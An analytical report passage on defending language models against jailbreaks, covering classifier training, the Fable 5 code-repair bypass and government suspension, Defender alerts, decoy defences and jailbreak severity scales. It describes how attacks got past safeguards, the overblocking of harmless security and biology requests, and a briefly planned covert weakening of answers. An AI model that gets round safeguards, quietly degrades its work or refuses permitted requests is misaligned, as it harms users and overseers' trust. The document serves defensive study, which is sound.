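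The confirmation covers only the start of a round, and every later step depends on it. SESG uses the blue team's description both to generate the samples and to check their labels. If the team drew the boundary in the wrong place, for example by treating all discussion of betting odds as harmful, the generated samples would contain that mistake and still pass the checks. Someone outside the team might catch such errors by reading a sample of the harmless prompts before each release.

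SESG could not handle only one threat, which was an attack in a language with little training data. After two failed attempts, the threat went to the blue team. The researchers blame the language models that write the samples, which are weak in such languages. AdaptiveGuard was also slow to learn attacks in Zulu. Translating prompts before classifying them, as DecipherGuard does, might help both systems if the translation is good enough.

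SESG also handles only single requests, or one request with its answer, because Sangfor's customers rarely send longer conversations. Its training data and tests therefore don't include attacks that build up over several turns. To cover them, SESG would need to generate whole conversations, including harmless ones that approach a sensitive subject step by step, as a student's questions often do.

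## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and the classifier built in reply

Sangfor retrains its guardrail on examples of attacks that have already got through. Anthropic trains its classifiers from written rules about what a model may help with, so it can prepare for a threat before it appears. In June 2026 it also had to respond to a reported jailbreak, which led the US government to restrict the newest Claude model. Anthropic retrained a classifier while the model was offline.

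### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic calls the rules a constitution. They set out which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first system trained this way:

1. Staff write the constitution.
2. A language model writes large numbers of example prompts and answers that fit its categories.
3. The researchers vary these examples automatically, so that the classifiers see similar content in different forms.
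4. They train the classifiers on the results, along with large pools of harmless text that help to keep false alarms down.

If staff later change a rule, they can generate new examples for it and train again.

An input classifier checks the prompt, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it. The output classifier helps against GCG and many-shot attacks, probably because a harmful answer is usually readable even when the prompt is strange. The input classifier can catch prompts designed to get an answer past the output classifier.

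In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed by about 24%.

Tests with people matter more than a fixed set of prompts, which can't adapt to a refusal. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed, Anthropic invited 183 outside testers to attack a prototype. The prototype was robust, but Anthropic found that it refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. In the later public challenge, only four people got answers to all eight questions.

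### The cheaper version of 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers had raised costs and increased refusals of harmless requests, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that addresses both problems.

It replaces the separate check on outputs with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. A list of temperatures and times could be part of a bread recipe or a step in making a weapon, and the question usually shows which.

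Reading whole conversations takes more computing, so the new system works in two stages. A light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Suppose the light classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the expensive one costs 100, and the light one passes on 2% of exchanges. The average cost is

1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units

instead of 100. If the expensive classifier then blocks 2.5% of the harmless exchanges it receives, the system refuses only 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.05% of harmless exchanges overall. The light classifier can therefore afford many false alarms. Its misses are more serious, because an attack that it lets through never reaches the second stage.

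The system also uses linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are numbers the main model already computes while processing the text, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe therefore adds almost no computation. It may also catch a prompt whose wording gets past a separate classifier, because the main model must still represent the request's meaning to answer it. Perez and Sharma combine the probes' scores with those of the external classifiers.

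The whole system reportedly uses one-fortieth of the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. This saving isn't comparable with the earlier figure of 24%, which measures the compute that protection adds to running a model. The system refused 0.05% of exchanges in production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give, though some attacks may have worked on some of the questions.

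### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user gets a notice.

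Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside group sent harmful cybersecurity requests in single messages, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

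Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards by presenting the search for software vulnerabilities as ordinary code repair. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way and in one case also wrote code showing how to attack the flaw.

The US government learned of the Amazon report and issued an export control directive on Friday 12 June, three days after the release. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user that day. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models and advises other developers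 to consider whether they could check their users' nationality.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that OpenAI, "seemingly spooked" by the case, had by then chosen a staggered release for its GPT-5.6 models.

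### How serious the bypass was

The government's reasons are known mostly through Anthropic. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

It's still easy to see why officials might have worried. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. If one research team could get past them within days, a better-funded attacker might get further.

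Anthropic replied that the findings gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same code, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-source Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to write the attack code succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5. Anthropic also warned that if every company had to recall a product over a bypass this narrow, releases of new frontier models would essentially stop. Techzine agreed that the bypass was minor and the government's response disproportionate, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics.

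These tests are good evidence that the reported findings did little harm, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. If the Amazon researchers used it on code with simple flaws, they would have found simple flaws whatever Fable 5 was capable of. A better test would apply the technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to such models, but it describes no test of this kind.

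Anthropic also describes the work the technique unlocked as routine and defensive. That description fits finding the vulnerabilities better than writing the attack code, which Anthropic itself classes as a high-risk restricted use that Fable 5 is supposed to block. Smaller models could write the code too, so the practical harm was probably slight, but the safeguards still failed to block something they were meant to block.

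### What the new classifier blocks

After the return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing attack code, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
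| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow |

Anthropic says most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the third row. It already blocked many such requests, and it trained the new classifier to also block the behaviour in the report. Blocking this behaviour precisely is difficult because a request to find and fix a flaw can look almost the same as the debugging requests in the fourth row. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

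Anthropic has not explained how it built the classifier's training data. In the experiments by Sangfor and by López-Ávila and colleagues, harmless examples that closely resembled the harmful ones substantially reduced overblocking. A classifier meant to catch attacks disguised as code repair would need many such examples, covering the ways developers ask for help with broken code, and Anthropic had less than three weeks to build one.

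Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone who repeats the reported technique may still get a similar answer. Rerouting makes sense if the aim is only to withhold what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 4.8, but then blocking these findings achieves little. The benefit would have to come from stopping the same technique on harder targets.

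### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic reports that the new safeguards block the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts behind the figure. Even with no failures, Anthropic would have needed about 300 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Those attempts would also have to vary the code and the wording as much as real attackers would, because repeating one prompt 300 times would reveal little about how the classifier handles variations of it.

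An attacker can also retry. If each independent attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of getting through, about half of all attackers would succeed within 69 attempts. But repeated attempts would also give Anthropic's monitoring more chances to detect the attack.

The figure also covers only the technique Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise. In the Rapid Response experiments, even the best guard did much worse on variants than on new attacks of the kinds it had trained on. Anthropic gives no separate figures for variants of the Amazon technique or for unrelated jailbreaks.

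Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the update. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is reassuring about the system in general, but it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved it, because the same description covers the older safeguards, which the Amazon researchers got past. Anthropic quotes no figures from CAISI's tests.

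The false positive rate is also missing. Suppose developers send ten million coding requests a day and 1,000 of them use the reported technique. A classifier that stopped 99% of those would block 990 attempts, but if it raised the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, it would also reroute about 10,000 more harmless requests every day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 990 attempts could have achieved, which is very little by Anthropic's own account of the reported findings.

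### Complaints about overblocking

Users had complained about the safeguards before the suspension. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable 5 rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a classifier. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that a journalist was moved to the older model after asking "What is protein?" Fable 5 answered the same question normally a day or so later.

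Anthropic's launch figures sound much milder, with classifiers intervening in fewer than 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US took this for a false positive rate of about 5% and objected that legitimate security prompts set off the classifiers far more often in his company's tests. But the 5% counts sessions with any intervention, including correct ones, and it averages over all users. Suppose 3% of sessions involve security work and the classifiers interrupt every one of them, along with 1% of all other sessions. The average would be

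0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 4%

Anthropic's figure would then be accurate even though every security specialist was interrupted in every session. To judge overblocking, an operator needs separate rates for the groups most likely to be affected.

At launch, Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, when a prompt seemed to be aimed at developing frontier language models. Critics called this "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Users can report a visible switch when the classifier is wrong. With a hidden limit, a researcher might conclude that the model was bad at the task, and Anthropic would not learn about the false positive.

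Anthropic defended the wide safety margin as necessary for an early release. It had blocked almost every biology query at first because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That choice helped people who wanted Fable 5 for other work, but it was much less useful to biologists and security teams, who mostly got the older model's answers.

### How Anthropic narrowed the classifiers

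Between August and November, Anthropic announced three rounds of changes that reduced the number of interventions.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer switches to an older model on biology queries |
| 1 September | New cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
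| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

The biology update shows how Anthropic revises a classifier when it has more time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. Most health questions and schoolwork now get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an older model, now Claude Opus 5.

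The size of the drop also shows how imprecise the original classifier was. If all the interventions that disappeared were on requests Anthropic now considers harmless, at most about 15% of the original biology interventions in its tests were on requests it still wants to block. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one.

The September figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% as a cut in false positives in one place and as a cut in all interventions in another. Part of the cut comes from a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Such requests no longer count as violations, so allowing those the old classifier correctly blocked lowers the number of interventions without making the classifier more accurate.

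Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably means the stricter set introduced in July. Some of the 60% may therefore only undo the overblocking that the urgent update caused. Without a figure for how much that update increased overblocking, nobody outside the company can tell how Fable 5.1 compares with the model released on 9 June.

The rule change is also relevant to the dispute with the government, because the new rules are closer to the position Anthropic defended in June, when it argued that finding flaws mainly helps the people who fix them. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic openly allowed the kind of work that made up most of the Amazon findings. It still restricts writing attack code and penetration testing, and it still reroutes requests to look for flaws in compiled programs.

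Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had two outside organisations test its cybersecurity safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Less severe ones may exist, and the company expects to keep finding them. It now also takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It has said it would set up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

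*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as before, despite the further drop in blocked requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards, which lets Anthropic consider who is asking when the prompt alone doesn't show whether a request is harmful.

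### Finding the next bypass

The Amazon researchers reported their jailbreak, but an attacker would have kept it private. Since June, Anthropic has used self-assessment to find unreported jailbreaks in its own traffic. After Fable 5 answers, the system adds a short instruction to judge whether the conversation involved a harmful request. The model outputs the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

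*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared these judgements with those of a stronger but more expensive classifier. At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The test measures agreement between two automated systems, so it can't show how much misuse both miss. A jailbreak that disguises the purpose of a request might also make the model's self-assessment wrong.

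Self-assessment comes after the answer, so it can't prevent the first harmful response, but it can show Anthropic what the blocking classifiers missed. Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified and helped improve the other classifiers. A false positive rate of 1% would still produce many false alarms on a busy service, so the priority scores matter for deciding which conversations people read first.

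Anthropic also needs to keep conversations long enough to study them. When it launched Fable 5, it required all customers, including businesses whose data is normally deleted at once, to let it store traffic for 30 days. Many customers disliked this. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that runs the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. By default, the customer does any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use the model with no data retention. If one of their users found a new jailbreak, Anthropic might have no transcript to train the next classifier on.

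## What a system does after it detects an attempt

A system can refuse a flagged request, reroute it to an older model (as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5), or give a false answer that makes the attacker believe the jailbreak worked. The table lists the main responses, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets a short refusal | The system |
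| Answer safely | The model explains how a scam works but doesn't write one | The system |
| Reroute | A weaker model answers the request | The system |
| Slow or restrict the account | The operator limits the user's requests per hour or suspends the account | The system can slow an account, but a person should usually decide on a suspension |
| Alert an analyst | The company's security team gets a notice | The system sends the alert, and a person decides what to do |
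| Return a decoy | The user gets a worthless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak | The system |

Active defence means doing more than refusing one request, such as restricting an account, alerting an analyst or returning a decoy. These measures can work against an attacker who would try again after a refusal. They can also do more harm than a refusal to someone the guardrail flagged by mistake.

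If the model is an agent that can use other software, the system can also stop its actions. Kumari reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that can block an agent's tool calls, and advises companies to require human approval for sensitive tasks.

### One jailbreak alert in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier that checks prompts sent to models on Azure, the company's cloud platform. Defender for Cloud, a security service for Azure customers, turns its detections into alerts:

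1. A user sends a prompt, and Prompt Shields classifies it as a jailbreak attempt.
2. Prompt Shields blocks the prompt or, as Microsoft Tech Community explains, only annotates it.
3. Defender for Cloud picks up the detection and alerts the customer's security team.
4. An analyst reads the alert and decides what to do.

Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists two versions of its jailbreak alert. One reports an attempt that Prompt Shields blocked. The other reports an attempt that Prompt Shields detected but let through, either because of the customer's filter settings or because confidence in the detection was low.

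Both have medium severity, although the second may need attention sooner because the prompt reached the model. It may have got through because the filter had low confidence, which makes a false alarm more likely, or because the customer set the filter only to annotate prompts, in which case it may be an obvious attack. An analyst would need to find out which applies and then read the model's answer.

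The alert also includes the suspicious segment of the prompt, the model and the affected resource, but not the full prompt history, according to jeffreyappel.nl, a security practitioner's blog. Leaving out the history gives the user some privacy, but it can make a false alarm hard to recognise. If a novelist pastes in a chapter where a character tries to trick a robot, the flagged sentence may look like an attack without the rest of the chapter to explain it.

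Customers also have to set the service up correctly. A workshop on Microsoft Tech Community tells participants to turn on prompt evidence before they start. Microsoft's *Overview*, written when the service was in preview, says that alerts triggered by prompts rely on Azure's content filter. A customer who turns off jailbreak detection in that filter would presumably lose the jailbreak alerts.

### What the analyst is supposed to do

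For jailbreaks, Microsoft's list of alerts gives only a link to general guidance on responding. In the workshop, participants deliberately trigger a jailbreak alert and two others, review the evidence, severity and identifiers of each, and save the prompt. They then look for connections between the alerts, tighten the system's security and repeat the test. Another guide on Microsoft Tech Community suggests ways to make each kind of alert less likely to recur.

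All these steps are recommendations for people to follow. The only automatic response to the jailbreak itself is to block or annotate one prompt. Microsoft's description of the alert does not indicate that Defender suspends the user.

Analysts also largely have to link repeated attempts themselves. Microsoft collects the AI alerts for security teams in its Defender XDR portal, but no jailbreak alert on its list becomes more severe when the same user tries again. One alert does count large numbers of identical requests, but it is meant to detect attackers trying to run up the customer's bill. An attacker who rewords a jailbreak after each refusal wouldn't trigger it.

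Suppose an analyst sees these four alerts about one application within an hour:

| Alert | Microsoft's severity |
|---|---|
| Someone probes the model's instructions and capabilities | Low |
| Prompt Shields detects a jailbreak but doesn't block it | Medium |
| Someone reaches the application through Tor, a network that hides users' locations | High |
| The application uses a tool in an unusual way | Low |

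Together, the four alerts suggest that someone explored the application, got a jailbreak through and made the model act on it. An analyst who read only high-severity alerts would see just the Tor connection, which could be innocent. The alert about the tool might be the most important, because it suggests that the attack had an effect.

The severity labels can't reflect such an effect, because Microsoft sets them by type of alert. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique. To follow that advice, the analyst has to find out what the model did after the prompt got through.

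### Decoys that stop an automated attack

An automated attack can try dozens of prompts before a person reads the first alert. Programs such as PAIR use a judge model's score of each answer to write a better prompt, so a refusal serves as a signal to change the prompt.

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly PAIR attacks got past an input filter. Of the attacks that succeeded, 12% did so on the first attempt, 36% within three attempts and all within five. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, at least 60% would have succeeded within three. The later prompts must have been better than the earlier ones, which fits the researchers' view that refusals help the attacker. They did not test an attacker who got no feedback, so how much refusals help is unknown.

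Their defence, ProAct, tries to end the attack early by giving the program a false success:

1. A language model checks whether the main model has refused a request. If it hasn't, the user gets the normal answer.
2. If it has, a second model writes a decoy that looks like a harmful answer but contains nothing useful. It sees only a short summary of the topic, so the original prompt can't manipulate it.
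3. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like a real jailbreak. If it doesn't, the second model tries again, up to a set limit.

Many decoys are strings of emoji, Base64 or other code that supposedly contain the instructions the attacker wanted. If the attacker's judge model accepts the decoy, the attack program stops.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, with four collections of harmful requests. Averaging their results gives these attack success rates:

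| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| TAP | 41.6% | 4.0% |
| DAGR (an earlier method by some of the same researchers) | 78.2% | 20.9% |
| X-Teaming | 85.0% | 42.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a 94% reduction in the attack success rate, is the best result from 96 combinations of model, attack and collection. On average, ProAct lowered the success rate from about 60% to 17%. The rate was below 5% in half the combinations with ProAct and in 18 of the 96 without it.

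ProAct was weaker against X-Teaming, probably because it acts only after the main model refuses, and a gradual attack may never cause a refusal. Adding a separate check on the model's answers let ProAct act in more cases, and X-Teaming then succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts against GPT-4.1 mini. DAGR still succeeded in 30% to 41%.

The small test sets may also make the defence look more effective than it is. When ProAct protected GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the X-Teaming attack succeeded on 11% of a sample of 100 requests. On the full collection of 3,817 requests, it succeeded on 29.7%, even though an input filter was added as another way to trigger decoys.

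### How long a decoy would fool an attacker

ProAct used GPT-4.1 mini to approve its decoys, and the attackers used the same model as their judge, so ProAct could test its decoys on the model it had to fool. GPT-5, a stronger judge, gave the decoys scores almost as high. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how fully an answer complied with the harmful request, the decoys averaged 4.52 with GPT-5 and 4.80 with GPT-4.1 mini.

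But an attacker who tried to decode the string would find nothing useful in it. In the experiments, the attack ends when the program stops, but a person could read the result, notice the trick and restart the program with a stricter judge. Decoys would therefore probably work best against people who run attack programs without checking the results, and less well once attackers expect them.

How the researchers measured success is also unclear. They say they took the rates from the attack programs' own reports, but a program fooled by a decoy would report it as a success. They must have separated decoys from real jailbreaks, but the paper doesn't explain how.

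Decoys can confuse the operator too. A company's own testers might report jailbreaks that never happened. An output check like the one in GuardrailAgent might classify a decoy as harmful and save the prompt that led to it as a successful attack. The operator would need to label every decoy in its internal logs.

### HoneyTrap and longer conversations

A honeypot is a fake target, such as a computer with no real data, that defenders set up to occupy attackers and study their methods. In *HoneyTrap* (2026), Li, Lin and colleagues apply the idea to conversations with a language model. Their system uses four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One stalls suspicious users with delays and vague replies. Another gives answers that seem helpful but aren't. A third records the attack, and the fourth adjusts the response as the conversation develops.

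The researchers wrote 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns and tried them on four models that are now old. A panel of language models judged whether each answer was harmful or misleading. The counts below are calculated from the paper's results for each type of attack and differ somewhat from its printed averages.

| Model | Successes with the best other defence | Successes with HoneyTrap | Attacks that got a misleading answer from HoneyTrap |
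|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 6 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 6 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 12 | 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 67 |

On the two OpenAI models, HoneyTrap stopped only two or three more attacks than the best alternative, a difference that could be due to chance. The gains on Llama and Gemini are larger. The last column shows that HoneyTrap usually produced the kind of answer its designers wanted, but a judge model's label is weak evidence that a real attacker would believe the answer.

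Li and colleagues also want HoneyTrap to waste attackers' time. It adds 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each exchange, which would annoy a person but hardly slow a program that runs many conversations at once. They report that attackers need anywhere from 39% more resources to 19.8 times as many, though these figures may not all measure the same thing.

The agent that records attacks may be useful even without the deception. Its report includes every message, the apparent strategy, the stage of the attack and an analysis of the whole conversation. An analyst could use it to see how an attack developed, which a single flagged segment in Defender doesn't show.

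### When a harmless user gets a decoy

A harmless user who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but a decoy hides the mistake. If a model wrongly refuses a nurse's question about a dangerous drug interaction, ProAct might return a meaningless string with a claim that it contains the full answer. HoneyTrap might give plausible but vague advice, and the nurse might act on it.

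Neither study measures how often this would happen. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about things like length and format. But ProAct intervenes only after a refusal, and models are unlikely to refuse such tasks. A better test would use harmless prompts that models often refuse, such as those in OR-Bench.

Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 harmless conversations about subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. The average score for the answers ranged from 7.1 to 8.4, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that the defence did not reduce quality, but their table has no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap.

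An example in the HoneyTrap paper shows how easily the system could mistake a harmless user for an attacker. A user asks whether politicians should be accountable, then whether to investigate substance abuse among leaders, and then about past leaders whose impairments affected major decisions. HoneyTrap's estimate that the user is malicious rises from 0.09 to 0.34 and then to 0.55. In the experiment, the conversation led up to a request for a defamatory article, but a history student could ask the same three questions.

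Because attacks are rare, most decoy answers could go to harmless users even if the detector's false positive rate is only 0.1%. An operator could limit decoys to accounts with several confirmed attacks and rule them out for subjects such as medicine, where a false answer could hurt someone.

### Rating a jailbreak to set the urgency of a response

A confirmed jailbreak can require anything from a routine fix to an emergency shutdown, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, is meant to help developers decide which ones to fix first. Tom's Hardware describes the lowest and highest scores for its four measures:

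| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
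| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two measures describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two how likely people are to find and use it. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets the minimum and maximum rating.

Suppose a researcher privately reports a jailbreak that gives full access to a model's ability to find software flaws and write malware. An expert has to guide the model at every step, and finding the technique took months and a large computing budget. Later, someone publishes a program that automates the technique. The last row of the table describes a different jailbreak that anyone can use, but it offers nothing that free tools don't already provide.

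| Invented case | Capability gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Same jailbreak after publication | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Public jailbreak with no gain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

A plain sum would rank the public jailbreak above the private report. The ceiling prevents this because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating, however easy it is to use. The floor should keep the private report from getting a low rating just because few people could repeat the attack.

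An operator could set a deadline for each rating. For the private report, it might search past traffic for the technique the same day and aim to retrain its classifier within a week. After publication, it might immediately block or reroute the affected kinds of request, accept more false alarms for a few days, and call in analysts overnight. The public jailbreak could wait for the next scheduled update. According to Tom's Hardware, a score of zero means that normal policies and security ratings can deal with a jailbreak, not that developers should ignore it.

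### What can change a rating

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's rating can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrated this in July with its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today.

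On this reasoning, the technique that Amazon's researchers reported for Fable 5 would score zero for capability gain if it could produce only what other models could already produce. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether that was the case, so a shared scale might have given them clearer terms but would not have settled the facts.

The two drafts use similar measures, but Anthropic's adds up the scores and treats the total as a minimum. Staff can raise the level, for example if they have no quick fix or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous, but they can't lower it. This protects against pressure to play down a problem, but an initial score that was too high would stay too high.

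How easily a jailbreak can be found is the simplest measure to express in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, reports that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak and estimated that an attacker would probably need more than $14,000. Such estimates can go out of date quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

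Other scales can rank the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)

The first three terms are the shares of companies, models and subjects for which the jailbreak works, and the last is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, these are 0.6, 0.7, 0.667 and 0.8, for a score of 6.95. The formula doesn't measure whether attackers could get the same answers elsewhere. A jailbreak that works on every chatbot but reveals only public information could therefore score highly, though it would provide no capability gain under the Forum's framework.

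Neither kind of score helps much in the first minutes after a Defender alert. The Forum's framework rates a technique, so someone first has to identify the technique and test what it can do. Measuring capability gain also requires giving the same task to other models. Until those tests finish, an operator could assume a high rating for any technique that gets past the safeguards of its most capable model, and lower it later.

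### Restricting accounts

Restricting an account can stop attacks that a check on single prompts would miss. In Zhao and colleagues' PAIR test, only 36% of the attacks that eventually succeeded did so within the first three attempts. Pausing the account after three refusals would therefore have prevented the other 64%, provided the attacker couldn't continue from another account.

A rule that restricts customers after three flags in a month would sometimes restrict harmless users. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.1% and a customer sends 1,000 harmless prompts a month. If the errors are independent, the customer has about an 8% chance of reaching three flags in that month. Raising the limit to five flags lowers the chance to about 0.4%.

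A guardrail's errors are rarely independent. A security specialist or crime novelist may send the same kind of prompt every day, and the guardrail may wrongly flag it every time. Counting those flags would make the operator more certain of a mistake. Before the operator suspends a user, a person should check whether the flags come from different kinds of evidence, such as a jailbreak prompt and a harmful answer, or repeat the same error.

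Alerts based on access patterns can also be false alarms. Microsoft warns that its alert for unusual access to an AI service may go off for valid requests if they differ enough from past use. This could happen when a company moves its staff to a new office or network.

Slowing an account is safer than suspending it, because the user can keep working and the operator can easily reverse the decision. An operator could slow an account automatically for an hour, then ask a person to approve anything longer. Users should get a reason and a way to appeal, although a detailed reason can help an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be to name the general policy but not the words or score that triggered the flag.

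Automatic bans could also deter people who test models in order to report flaws. AI Frontiers argues that outside researchers need effective ways to report jailbreaks. If researchers lose their accounts for testing, some may stop looking for flaws or publish what they find without telling the company first.

### Logs and unread alerts

An analyst investigating repeated attempts needs records from more than one prompt. Those records may contain medical questions, business secrets or personal data, including those of people the guardrail flagged by mistake. A report like HoneyTrap's also attributes a strategy and a goal to the user, so if the flag was wrong, the company holds a detailed but false account of that person's intentions.

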